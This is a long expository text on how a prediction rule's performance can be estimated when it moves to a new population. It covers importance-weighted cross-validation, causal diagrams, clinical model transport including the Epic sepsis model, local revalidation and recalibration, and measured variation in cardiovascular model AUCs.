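The map of the two valleys goes wrong because its features leave out logging. Suppose the mapmaker adds a record of logging and assumes that places with the same rainfall, temperature, soil and logging history have the same distribution of wood. If the surveyed valley includes some logged areas, the mapmaker can then calculate the rule's error in the other valley without measuring wood there.

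Many statisticians and machine-learning researchers think an analyst can calculate a rule's performance in Q from outcomes observed in P, given a sample of the features in Q and an explicit assumption about what stays the same between P and Q. This approach is most appealing when outcomes in Q take years to arrive or need specialised assessments that few hospitals carry out.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

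Under covariate shift, a fixed rule's average loss at each x, written ℓ(x), is the same in both populations, because the outcome depends on the features in the same way. If p and q are the densities of the features in P and Q, the rule's expected loss in Q is

R(f; Q) = ∫ ℓ(x) q(x) dx = ∫ ℓ(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · p(x) dx = E[w(X) · L(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

The middle step multiplies and divides by p(x), which turns an average over Q into a weighted average over P. The ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the importance weight.

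In 2000 Hidetoshi Shimodaira used these weights to fit models. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied them to the cross-validation score. The analyst runs cross-validation as usual but multiplies the loss on each held-out case by that case's weight before averaging. When each fold contains one case, the expected score is exactly the expected loss in Q of rules fitted to n − 1 cases from P. The proof applies the equation above to each case, which is valid because the held-out case did not influence the rule that predicts it. The result holds for any loss function and any fitting method, provided the analyst knows the weights.

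Suppose a rule has an average loss of 0.1 for young patients and 0.3 for old ones. Young patients make up 80% of P but only 30% of Q. Ordinary cross-validation gives

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14.

The weight is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for a young patient and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for an old one, so the weighted score is

0.8 × 0.375 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.3 = 0.24,

which is the rule's true loss in Q.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. In a sample of 1,000, the 200 old patients carry 70% of the total weight. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²), or about 390, so the 1,000 cases provide roughly as much information as 390 cases drawn directly from Q.

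The correction also depends on the assumption. If old patients in Q are harder to predict than old patients in P, with an average loss of 0.45, the rule's true loss in Q is 0.345, but the weighted score is still 0.24.

### Overlap and a stable outcome rule

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, set out two conditions for the calculation to work. One is overlap, meaning that every combination of features found in Q can also occur in P. If P had no old patients, no weighting could make up for their absence. If P had only a few, they would need such large weights that the score would depend almost entirely on them.

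The other condition, a stable outcome rule, is that cases with the same features have the same distribution of outcomes in P and Q. The same average outcome is not enough, because if the noise around the average doubles in Q, the best prediction for each case stays the same but the squared error rises.

Neither condition requires the prediction rule to be accurate. The analyst can estimate the loss in Q of a badly fitting straight line as easily as that of a perfect model. The features that make outcomes comparable may include some that the rule does not use. For example, a rule might use only age and blood pressure, while the weights also account for income and previous illness.

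Analysts rarely know the two densities, and estimating them separately is hard with many features. Steingrimsson and colleagues pool the two samples and fit a model to predict which population each case came from. The odds that a case with given features came from Q are proportional to its importance weight. With 1,000 patients from P and 500 from Q, the pool in the example contains 800 young patients from P and 150 from Q, so the odds for a young patient are 150/800 = 0.1875. For an old patient they are 350/200 = 1.75. Doubling both odds, because the sample from P is twice as large, gives the weights of 0.375 and 3.5. Other methods, such as kernel mean matching, estimate the ratio of the densities directly.

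### Using the weights to choose a rule

Weights can matter as much for choosing a rule as for judging it. Steingrimsson and colleagues simulated an outcome that rises along a curve as a single feature, X, increases. The noise also grows with X, and high values of X were more common in Q. They fitted a curve of the right form and a straight line, each with and without weights, and averaged the results of 10,000 runs.

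| Rule | True squared error in Q | Unweighted estimate from P | Weighted estimate from P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, fitted without weights | 45.8 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| Curve, fitted with weights | 46.2 | 22.8 | 46.2 |
| Straight line, fitted without weights | 66.3 | 34.5 | 66.3 |
| Straight line, fitted with weights | 58.0 | 43.6 | 57.9 |

The unweighted estimates are far too low because the rules had mostly been tested where prediction was easy. They would also mislead an analyst choosing between the two straight lines, because the line fitted without weights has a lower error in P (34.5 against 43.6) but a higher error in Q. The simulation was designed to satisfy both conditions, so it shows that the method works when they hold, but not how often they hold.

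Weighted fitting improved the straight line but slightly harmed the curve, because a model that already has the right form only loses precision when weighted. Some critics therefore argue that a flexible enough model makes weighting unnecessary. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* answers that very flexible models have a huge variance, so analysts still have to choose how flexible to be. They usually choose by cross-validation, but the ordinary cross-validation score is biased under covariate shift.

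Sugiyama and colleagues let the analyst raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1 when fitting the model, where 0 ignores the weights and 1 uses them in full. In a simulation with 150 cases, they fitted a straight line to a curve and tested it mostly beyond the bulk of the training data. The average test error was 0.077 when they chose the power by weighted cross-validation, 0.356 when they used ordinary cross-validation, and 0.069 with the best power for each run.

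The gains were much smaller on real data. Sugiyama and colleagues tried the method on 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, where the task was to predict which of two movements the person intended. The recordings change between sessions, so the training and test data differ. Weighted cross-validation chose a better classifier than ordinary cross-validation in three sets, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and an equally good one in the other 11. The weights were estimates, and brain signals may change between sessions in ways that covariate shift does not describe.

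### Weighting the test sites of a map

Weighting also offers a way out of the ecologists' dispute over spatial blocks. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, let the analyst test the map at many distances and then weight the results to match the distances at which people will use it. They call the method target-weighted cross-validation:

1. For every place on the map, record its environmental features and its distance from the nearest survey site.
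2. Hold out one survey site at a time, along with all other sites within a buffer around it. Vary the radius of the buffer, so that some tests are close to the remaining sites and others are far away.
3. Fit the model to the remaining sites, predict the held-out site and record the loss, the site's features and its distance from the nearest remaining site.
4. Sort each feature and the distances into a few classes. Adjust the weights of the tests until each class has the same share of the total weight as it has of the map.
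5. Average the losses using these weights.

Survey researchers call the adjustment in step 4 raking. It is more stable than estimating a density ratio over many features, but it matches each feature separately. For example, a map may have many remote mountains, while all the remote tests are in lowlands and all the mountain tests are near other sites. The weights could then match the map's share of remote places and its share of mountains even though no test was on a remote mountain.

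Brenning and Suesse simulated surveys of 200 sites, some spread at random, some clustered and some concentrated at one end of an environmental gradient. Ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error for the clustered and concentrated surveys, and holding out whole blocks tended to overestimate it. Their weighted estimates, which used buffers, were nearly unbiased for all three kinds of survey. Importance weights estimated with logistic regression did about as well when combined with the same buffers. Matching distance alone corrected the estimates only for the clustered surveys, because the concentrated ones were also unrepresentative of the environment.

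The study then mapped nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany. Half of the 503 monitoring stations were in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution varies more and is harder to predict. Weighting typically lowered the estimated error by 15% to 35%, because most of the map is rural. The lower estimate is plausible, but the study had no measurements from a random sample of places to check it against. The effective sample size was only 63, so a small number of stations largely determined the result.

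Some uses of a map rule out importance weights. *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings* (2024) gives the example of someone who cares about predictions at a few specific locations. The target distribution then has no density over the region, so there is no density ratio to estimate.

### The correction for prevalence shift

A similar correction works for prevalence shift. Sugiyama and colleagues note that the weight is then Q(y)/P(y), which depends on the outcome instead of the features.

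In the earlier example of a medical test, half the patients in P are sick but only 10% in Q. The test misses 40% of the sick and gives a false alarm for 10% of the healthy. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the sick and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the healthy, so the weighted error rate is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.13,

which is correct.

The analyst can also correct the predictions by multiplying the predicted odds of illness by the ratio of the overall odds in Q to the overall odds in P. In P, the odds of illness after a positive test are 6 to 1. The overall odds are 1 to 1 in P and 1 to 9 in Q, so the corrected odds after a positive test are 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.

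Both corrections require the frequency of the illness in Q, which may be available from a disease register. Otherwise the analyst can calculate it from the share of positive tests, but only by assuming prevalence shift. If 15% of patients in Q test positive and a fraction π are sick, then 0.6π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.15, so π is 0.1.

### What causal diagrams add

Whether to assume covariate shift or prevalence shift depends on how the data arise, which a causal diagram can record by drawing an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In 2011 the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim set out a formal theory of what carries over between populations. They used selection diagrams, in which an extra marker points at each variable whose mechanism may differ between P and Q. The arrows show whether a set of features supports a stable predictor, which it does if the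 marker provides no further information about the outcome once those features are known.

Suppose age affects the risk of an illness, and doctors prescribe a drug partly according to whether they think a patient has it. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so the marker points at the drug. Among patients of one age, 20% are ill in both P and Q. In P, doctors give the drug to 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, so 69% of the patients taking it are ill. In Q, they give it to the same share of the ill but also, as a precaution, to 60% of the healthy, so only 27% of the patients taking it are ill. A rule that uses the drug to predict illness will fail in Q, while a rule that uses age alone will work as well in Q as in P for patients of each age.

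Unlike weighting, this approach requires no data from Q. It can also show when no stable predictor exists. If the marker points at the illness, perhaps because a new strain is spreading in Q, no set of features is guaranteed to give the same risk in both hospitals.

Dropping the drug may waste information. If it lowers patients' temperatures, doctors need to know who has taken it before they can interpret a temperature reading. Adarsh Subbaswamy, Peter Schulam and Suchi Saria proposed a method in 2018, the graph surgery estimator, that removes the unstable mechanism and keeps the variable. In this example, the chance of illness would be proportional to

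P(illness | age) × P(temperature | illness, drug).

The formula uses the drug to interpret the temperature but leaves out P(drug | illness), the prescribing habits that differ between hospitals.

The results are reliable only if the diagram is correct, so someone has to know that prescribing differs between the hospitals and that the effect of age is the same across them. Ploddi and colleagues report that developers of medical prediction rules seldom use such causal methods, perhaps because few know about them.

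### Diagnosis and prognosis

Even a very simple diagram can show which performance measure is likely to change. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) considers what happens when a rule moves to a clinic with a different mix of patients. He defines a change in the mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same.

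Prognosis usually runs from cause to effect, as when doctors use age and cholesterol to predict a heart attack. In that case, a different mix of patients at a new clinic is covariate shift. If the predicted risk is correct for every combination of features, it remains correct at the new clinic, so calibration is stable, but discrimination can change. Suppose a rule correctly gives younger patients a 10% risk and older patients a 30% risk. Where half the patients are older, its AUC is 0.66. At a clinic that sees only older patients, everyone gets the same correct prediction of 30%, and the AUC is 0.5.

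Diagnosis usually means inferring a cause from its effects, as when doctors infer a disease from its symptoms. A different mix of patients is then a prevalence shift, in which the proportion who are sick changes but the distribution of features among the sick and among the healthy does not. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC depend only on those two distributions, so discrimination stays stable while calibration changes. The medical test above still detects 60% of the sick in Q, but people who test positive there are much less likely to be ill.

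Stable calibration and discrimination may be weaker evidence for the rule than they seem, because the two clinics may have had similar patients. The rule passes a harder test when one measure changes and the other stays stable, as the diagram predicts.

Van Amsterdam checked part of this theory using published evaluations of cardiovascular rules. He compared the original AUCs of 342 rules with their AUCs in 1,170 later external validations. The variance of the relative change in AUC was 8.2 times as large for prognostic rules as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). This agrees with the theory, but the diagnostic variance comes from only 16 validations of 11 rules. The variances also include sampling error, so differences in study size could explain some of the gap. The data contained no usable measures of calibration, so he could not test the other half of the theory.

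Real rules often use both causes and effects of the outcome as predictors. A diagnostic rule may include age, a cause of the disease, and symptoms, which are its effects. Van Amsterdam also acknowledges that systematic reviews find that sensitivity and specificity vary with how common a disease is, which should not happen if only prevalence changes.

### Why clinical models fail between sites

*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that hospital records have a stable outcome rule. In 1961 Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Researchers who later saw similar failures across three sites attributed them to differences in the conditional probabilities, which weighting by features cannot correct.

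Some failures come from choices that analysts control, such as overfitting, leakage or inconsistent definitions. A commercial model for predicting sepsis did worse in an outside evaluation partly because the evaluators defined sepsis more carefully. Other failures occur because a model predicts something different from what the decision requires. A 1997 model predicted which pneumonia patients would survive with hospital care, but its developers wanted to know whom doctors could safely send home. Patients with asthma had a good survival rate because hospitals tended to put them straight into intensive care, and they would have been in much greater danger at home.

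Other failures come from how hospitals produce data. Records contain test results, images and billing codes, which reflect the disease only indirectly. Doctors decide which tests to order and when, and those decisions depend on habits, equipment and money. If one hospital gives every patient a certain blood test and another orders it only when a doctor is worried, the same result can indicate different risks at the two hospitals. A powerful model can even learn to identify which machine took a chest X-ray from its pixels. P(y | x) can therefore differ between hospitals even if the disease behaves identically in both, because x is only what the staff recorded.

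Nobody seems to have measured how many failures come from each source. Lasko and colleagues suspect that differences in how hospitals produce data cause many of the failures. They think these differences affect nearly everything in a medical record, so removing all unstable features could ruin a model's performance.

They propose splitting the model in two. A process model, fitted separately at each hospital, would estimate the patient's underlying condition from the local records. A disease model, shared by all hospitals, would then make the prediction from that condition. Researchers working on eye disease have already built something similar. Their model used retinal scans to determine which patients needed a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on the original type of scanner and 46% on a new type. The researchers retrained only the part that identifies layers of tissue in the scan, and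 the error rate on the new type fell to 3%.

This is good evidence that a carefully chosen part of a model can stay stable. But the researchers knew which underlying features mattered and could label them on scans from the new machine, which is rarely possible with ordinary hospital records. To measure the 3% error rate, they also needed correct referral decisions for patients scanned on the new machine.

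### An assumption the source data cannot test

The main objection to this approach is that data from P cannot test the assumption it depends on. In the example of young and old patients, the outcomes in P and the features in Q would be the same whether the old patients in Q had an average loss of 0.3 or 0.45. Weighting can also make the estimate worse. If the old patients' average loss in Q were 0.1, the true average loss across Q would be 0.10, and the ordinary score of 0.14 would be closer to it than the weighted score of 0.24.

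Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, describe the stable outcome rule as "untestable" without outcomes from Q, whereas analysts can in principle check overlap by comparing the features in the two samples. They therefore calculate how much the prediction rule's estimated loss in Q would change if the outcome rule were not stable. For a yes-or-no outcome, they multiply the odds of the outcome at every x by the same factor and recalculate the loss for a range of factors.

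The medical test shows how this works. The table assumes that 15% of patients in Q test positive.

| Odds of illness in Q, relative to P, for patients with the same test result | Share of patients in Q who are ill | Rule's error rate in Q |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 41% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 39% | 28% |
| 1/3 | 21% | 16% |
| 1/9 (prevalence shift) | 10% | 13% |

Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest using outside knowledge of how common the outcome is to decide which factors are reasonable. If local doctors are confident that 10% to 20% of their patients are ill, the error rate is about 13% to 16%, and the analyst can rule out covariate shift. This is better than reporting 28% with a narrow error bar. But the method applies the same factor to everyone, so it would not cover a change that affected only older patients.

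Defenders of stated assumptions can fairly reply that everyone who uses a rule in a new place assumes something about it. A doctor who trusts a rule in a fourth hospital because it worked in three others is assuming that the fourth is similar, usually without saying in what respect. Writing the assumption down lets people who know the fourth hospital dispute it.

Data from several hospitals also allow a partial test, in which an analyst treats one hospital as Q, estimates the rule's loss there by weighting cases from the others, and compares the estimate with the actual loss. A large error would show that the outcome rule is not stable across those hospitals. If the error is small, that is encouraging, but the next hospital might still differ in a way that none of these did.

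Future periods are harder still, because the analyst lacks even the features. Baranovski (2026) points out in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* that weighting towards a target requires either the target's distribution or a sample from it, and the analyst has neither for a future period.

Where outcomes from Q are available, a small number may be enough to show that an assumption is wrong. Suppose each loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the old patients' average loss of 0.3 in P is an error rate of 30%. If their error rate in Q is 45%, a test on 100 old patients from Q would detect the difference nearly nine times in ten.

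## The view that every site must test the rule itself and keep testing

Some medical researchers want every hospital to test a prediction rule on its own patients before using it, and to keep testing it for as long as it is in use. If a hundred past patients from Q can show that an assumption is wrong, a hospital may do better to check its own patients than to argue about assumptions.

### Why no validation is final

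Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Every rule in the study ranked patients better at the cancer centres.

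Their best example of measurement is a neural network that detected hip fractures in X-rays, with an AUC of 0.78 on randomly held-out images. When researchers compared only patients of similar age, weight and medical history, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the images on factors such as scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. The network had apparently learned much about how those hospitals used their scanners. Improving the measurements can also make predictions worse, because a rule fitted to hurried blood-pressure readings has weights that suit hurried ones.

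EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, its average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC, which measures discrimination, showed no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have missed the growing gap between predicted and actual deaths.

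Van Calster and colleagues conclude that an external validation measures performance at only one place and time, and that even good results at dozens of sites cannot guarantee a good result at the next. That is true, but few empirical claims could come with such a guarantee. They also say that consistent results across many varied sites would be important and reassuring. How much a local test adds depends on how much performance really varies between sites. The variation can be large. The median AUC of 104 cardiovascular models fell from 0.76 to 0.64 on outside data.

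### Recurring local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, go further and would replace external validation. They note that researchers often choose external data sets because they are available, not because they resemble the places where doctors will use the model. Many models also rely on features that reflect how a hospital works, such as which tests its doctors order, so they would want an explanation if a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

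Their alternative, recurring local validation, comes from software engineering, where companies routinely monitor and update models in use. The steps below combine it with the options for updating a model that Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, found in a review of 70 guidance papers:

1. Apply the model to the hospital's past records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.
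2. Run the model silently on current patients, storing its predictions without showing them to doctors.
3. Collect the outcomes and check discrimination and calibration.
4. Keep the model if both are good enough. If it ranks patients well but its risks are too high, too low or too extreme, recalibrate it. If it ranks them badly, refit it to local cases, add features or withdraw it.
5. Once the model is in use, repeat steps 3 and 4 at regular intervals.

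If the hospital refits the model on its own patients, ordinary cross-validation becomes useful again, because the model is fitted and used in the same population. The performance estimate holds until the patients, measurements or treatments change.

### Recalibrating the intercept and slope

Recalibration leaves the features and their relative weights alone and adjusts only the final risk:

ln(new odds) = a + b · ln(old odds).

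The intercept a raises or lowers every prediction. A slope b below 1 pulls very high and very low predictions towards the middle, which is the usual correction for an overfitted rule.

Sometimes a new intercept is enough. For EuroSCORE in 2011, keeping b at 1 and setting

a = ln(0.028/0.972) − ln(0.076/0.924) = −1.05

would turn a predicted risk of 7.6% into 2.8%, and one of 20% into 8%. If hospitals had corrected the intercept in this way in 2001 and then left it alone, a typical prediction in 2011 would still have been about 5.6%, twice the actual death rate.

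In other cases the slope is wrong as well. Suppose a rule gives half of a hospital's patients a 5% risk and the other half a 50% risk, but the true risks are 10% and 30%. The predictions are too high on average, so correcting the intercept alone would lower both and make the 5% even less accurate. With a = −0.85 and b = 0.46, the rule gives the correct 10% and 30%, and a prediction of 80% would become 45%.

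Neither adjustment changes the order in which the rule ranks patients, provided b is positive. Recalibration therefore cannot improve the AUC.

### How many outcomes a check needs

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, agree with Steyerberg that a validation study needs at least 100 patients with the outcome, but consider 200 or more ideal. If the outcome is rare, 100 cases are enough to estimate the ratio of observed to predicted cases to within about 20%.

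Checking calibration across the whole range of risk takes more data. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a COVID-19 model assumed to be perfectly calibrated, each with 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, estimates of the actual risk ranged from about 0 to 30%. Riley and colleagues recommend calculating the sample size for each model and setting instead of using rules of thumb, because precision also depends on how widely the predictions spread. According to *External validation of clinical prediction models*, even 200 cases can be too few to measure calibration precisely.

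Small hospitals may take a long time to reach 100 sepsis cases. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) studied a Massachusetts hospital group that includes two critical access hospitals, an American category for small, mostly rural hospitals. In five and a half months, these two together had 102 sepsis cases by one common definition and 31 by a stricter one. If each had half the cases, it would need about 11 months to reach 100 by the first definition and about three years by the second.

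But a small sample can still expose a large error. For 500 heart operations in 2011, EuroSCORE would have predicted 38 deaths when about 14 occurred, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Youssef and colleagues add that a little local data can be enough to adapt a model, and cite a model that researchers adapted to COVID-19 using cases from the first weeks of the pandemic. This reply is weaker, because a sample large enough to improve a model can still be too small to show how well the improved model performs.

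Hospitals of any size have trouble testing a rule when the outcomes it predicts take years to appear. A silent trial of a rule that predicts heart failure within five years would take at least five years. Hospitals can use old records instead, but these test the rule on patients from at least five years ago. Alarms that don't rely on outcome data may reveal a change sooner, but they cannot measure the rule's error.

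### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model to warn doctors of it, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company's documentation gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers tested the model on about 38,500 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

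The drop came from differences in measurement as well as the move to Michigan. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a doctor intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a doctor had intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong.

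Epic replied that hospitals should tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's alert threshold was low. According to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the company also complained that the researchers had not calibrated the model to their own patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but neither a new threshold nor recalibration could have raised the AUC.

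University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the Epic sepsis model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before a patient's tests or treatment. Its predictions may have reflected doctors' own suspicions, since its inputs included antibiotics. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

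In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can fit to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had fitted it locally.

| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerted patients with sepsis |
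|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. The new version is clearly better, but Epic changed the type of model as well as allowing local fitting. Nobody in the study ran the new version without local fitting, so it is unknown how much local fitting contributed.

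These results also depend on how the evaluator measures performance. The AUCs in the table are calculated per visit. When Wong and colleagues scored each prediction separately, over the rest of the patient's stay, Emory's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.76. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

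Dutta and colleagues ran the kind of silent test that Youssef and colleagues recommend. Their hospital group fitted the second version to about 250,000 visits from 2023, then ran it on 198,494 visits in 2024 without showing doctors the scores. The AUC was 0.89 for the definition of sepsis used to fit it, and 0.94 and 0.85 for two other standard definitions. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, 11% of alerts were correct, so the hospitals could estimate how many alerts would be false before showing any to doctors.

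Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### When a model changes the outcomes

Testing becomes harder once doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would fall ill, as would 10 of the other 900. Doctors treat everyone with an alert and prevent 30 of the 40 illnesses. In the records, only 10% of alerts then appear correct instead of 40%, and the model appears to have caught half of all cases instead of 80%. If the hospital lowered the predicted risks to match, doctors might stop treating the patients whom the treatment protects.

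Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show by simulation that a model's measured performance falls as it prevents more illness, even though its predictions are as good as ever. One solution is to withhold the predictions for randomly chosen patients, but this is hard to justify once doctors rely on them. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how much the model has changed the overall rate of illness and correct for it:

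corrected share of correct alerts = observed share − (change in the rate of illness) / (share of patients with alerts).

In the example, the rate of illness fell from 5% to 2%, so the corrected share is 0.10 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.40, which is right. In practice, the hospital would have to estimate the treatment's effect from its records and assume that the records include every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which no data can fully test. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes.

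Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders. They found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which suggests the effect was small. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts. The silent period before a model goes into use may therefore be a hospital's only chance to test it on outcomes the model has not influenced.

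### Local results and other hospitals

A good result at one site is weak evidence that a model will work at another. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. Youssef and colleagues accept this because they see no need for one model to work everywhere. They also reject the idea that a hospital could skip its own test if a similar hospital had good results. Nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and two hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines.

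A hospital still has to decide which models are worth testing, and results from elsewhere are the obvious guide. Van Calster and colleagues' position is better here because they want local tests as well as more studies across many sites. Such studies are often missing. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) found that only 9 of 59 publications on predicting lung complications of surgery had tested a model at an outside institution.

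### Regulation and cost

Regulators have made it easier to update models but seldom require hospitals to test them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued guidance on change control plans, which let a manufacturer specify changes in advance. Yet *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2025 review, cites a finding that only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models included plans for monitoring after release. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, describes monitoring and recalibration as "rarely funded and even more rarely mandated".

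An editorial on the 2021 Michigan study argued that health systems should employ data scientists to evaluate models locally. It also warned that hospitals might be unable to check complex models, which would leave more of the work to developers.

*SMART*, a 2026 proposal for documenting clinical AI, gives an example of a monitoring plan in which the hospital reviews calibration and AUC every three months, and revalidates the model if the AUC drops below 0.72 or the outcome's frequency shifts by more than 10%. Fixed triggers like these suit large hospitals better than small ones. At a hospital with only 15 cases in each three-month period, the measured AUC of a model whose true AUC is a steady 0.78 would fall below 0.72 about one time in five by chance.

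## How much performance varies from one setting to another

If a rule performed almost equally well at every hospital, local tests would add little. Cross-validation's limitation would seldom matter, because a score from P would usually be close to the rule's true performance in Q.

Two quantities matter: the average change in performance when rules move to new settings, and the between-setting standard deviation, τ, which is the spread of one rule's true performance around its own average. An analyst who expects the AUC to fall by 0.05 on average can subtract that amount from the score. Subtraction cannot correct for the spread, because the rule may perform better or worse than its average at the next hospital.

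### Cardiovascular models

Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, estimated τ for 469 models that predict cardiovascular outcomes, using 1,603 external validations from a public registry. About half the models had only one validation, too few to estimate τ for that model alone. They therefore assumed that τ follows a lognormal distribution across models and estimated that distribution from all the models together. Their method, like Schmidt and Hunter's for job tests, separates real variation from sampling error.

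The mean τ was 0.055, with a standard deviation of 0.015. In the fitted distribution, 95% of models have a τ between about 0.03 and 0.09. τ cannot be exactly zero under a lognormal distribution, but the fitted values could have been very close to zero if many models had performed equally well everywhere.

The models' average AUCs had a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The AUC therefore depends almost as much on the setting as on the model.

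As in leave-one-group-out cross-validation, the 95% prediction interval for a new setting combines τ with the standard error of the average AUC. Further validations shrink the standard error towards zero but don't change τ, so the interval can never be narrower than ±1.96τ. If τ is 0.055 and each validation has a standard error of 0.03, the interval is ±0.16 after one validation, ±0.12 after five and ±0.11 after twenty, and it stays at ±0.11 however many more researchers carry out. EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model, had 83 external validations in the registry, enough to estimate its average AUC quite precisely, but its AUC at the next hospital remains uncertain.

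The CRUSADE score, which predicts major bleeding in patients with a common type of heart attack, shows how misleading one good validation can be. Its first external validation, in 2010, gave an AUC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87). By 2017 there had been eight more, with AUCs from 0.51 to 0.81, and only two fell inside that interval. The pooled AUC from all nine was 0.69 (confidence interval 0.63 to 0.76). The standard deviation of the AUC between settings (τ) was 0.09, which is high even for this registry. The prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.50 to 0.89, so a hospital adopting CRUSADE could find that it predicts bleeding very well or no better than chance.

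Van Leeuwen and colleagues recommend assuming a realistic τ from the start and allowing for the fact that an unusually good first result is probably due partly to luck. For CRUSADE, combining the first result with the typical τ and the typical average AUC would have given an expected AUC of 0.78 in a new setting, with a range from 0.64 to 0.92. That range is far more realistic than 0.77 to 0.87, although three of the eight later results still fell below it, partly because of sampling error.

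They also checked this approach by predicting the result of each model's next validation from its earlier ones. With only one earlier validation, the standard methods set τ to zero, and their intervals were much too narrow. Fixing τ at 0.055 instead produced intervals that contained the next result nearly 95% of the time.

These figures come from one branch of medicine, and the validations differ in country, period and type of patient. Performance seems to vary less between settings that have more in common. Across the 225 English practices, τ for the eight-feature heart-failure rule was about 0.024 on the AUC scale. In the stroke trial, where every country followed the same protocol, moving a rule to a new country lowered its AUC by only 0.012 on average.

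### The average fall

Most reviews report the average change instead of τ. *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues, 2015) found later tests for only 32 of 127 newly published models. The median change in AUC was −0.05. The AUC fell by at least 0.03 in 19 of the 32 models and did not rise by that much in any.

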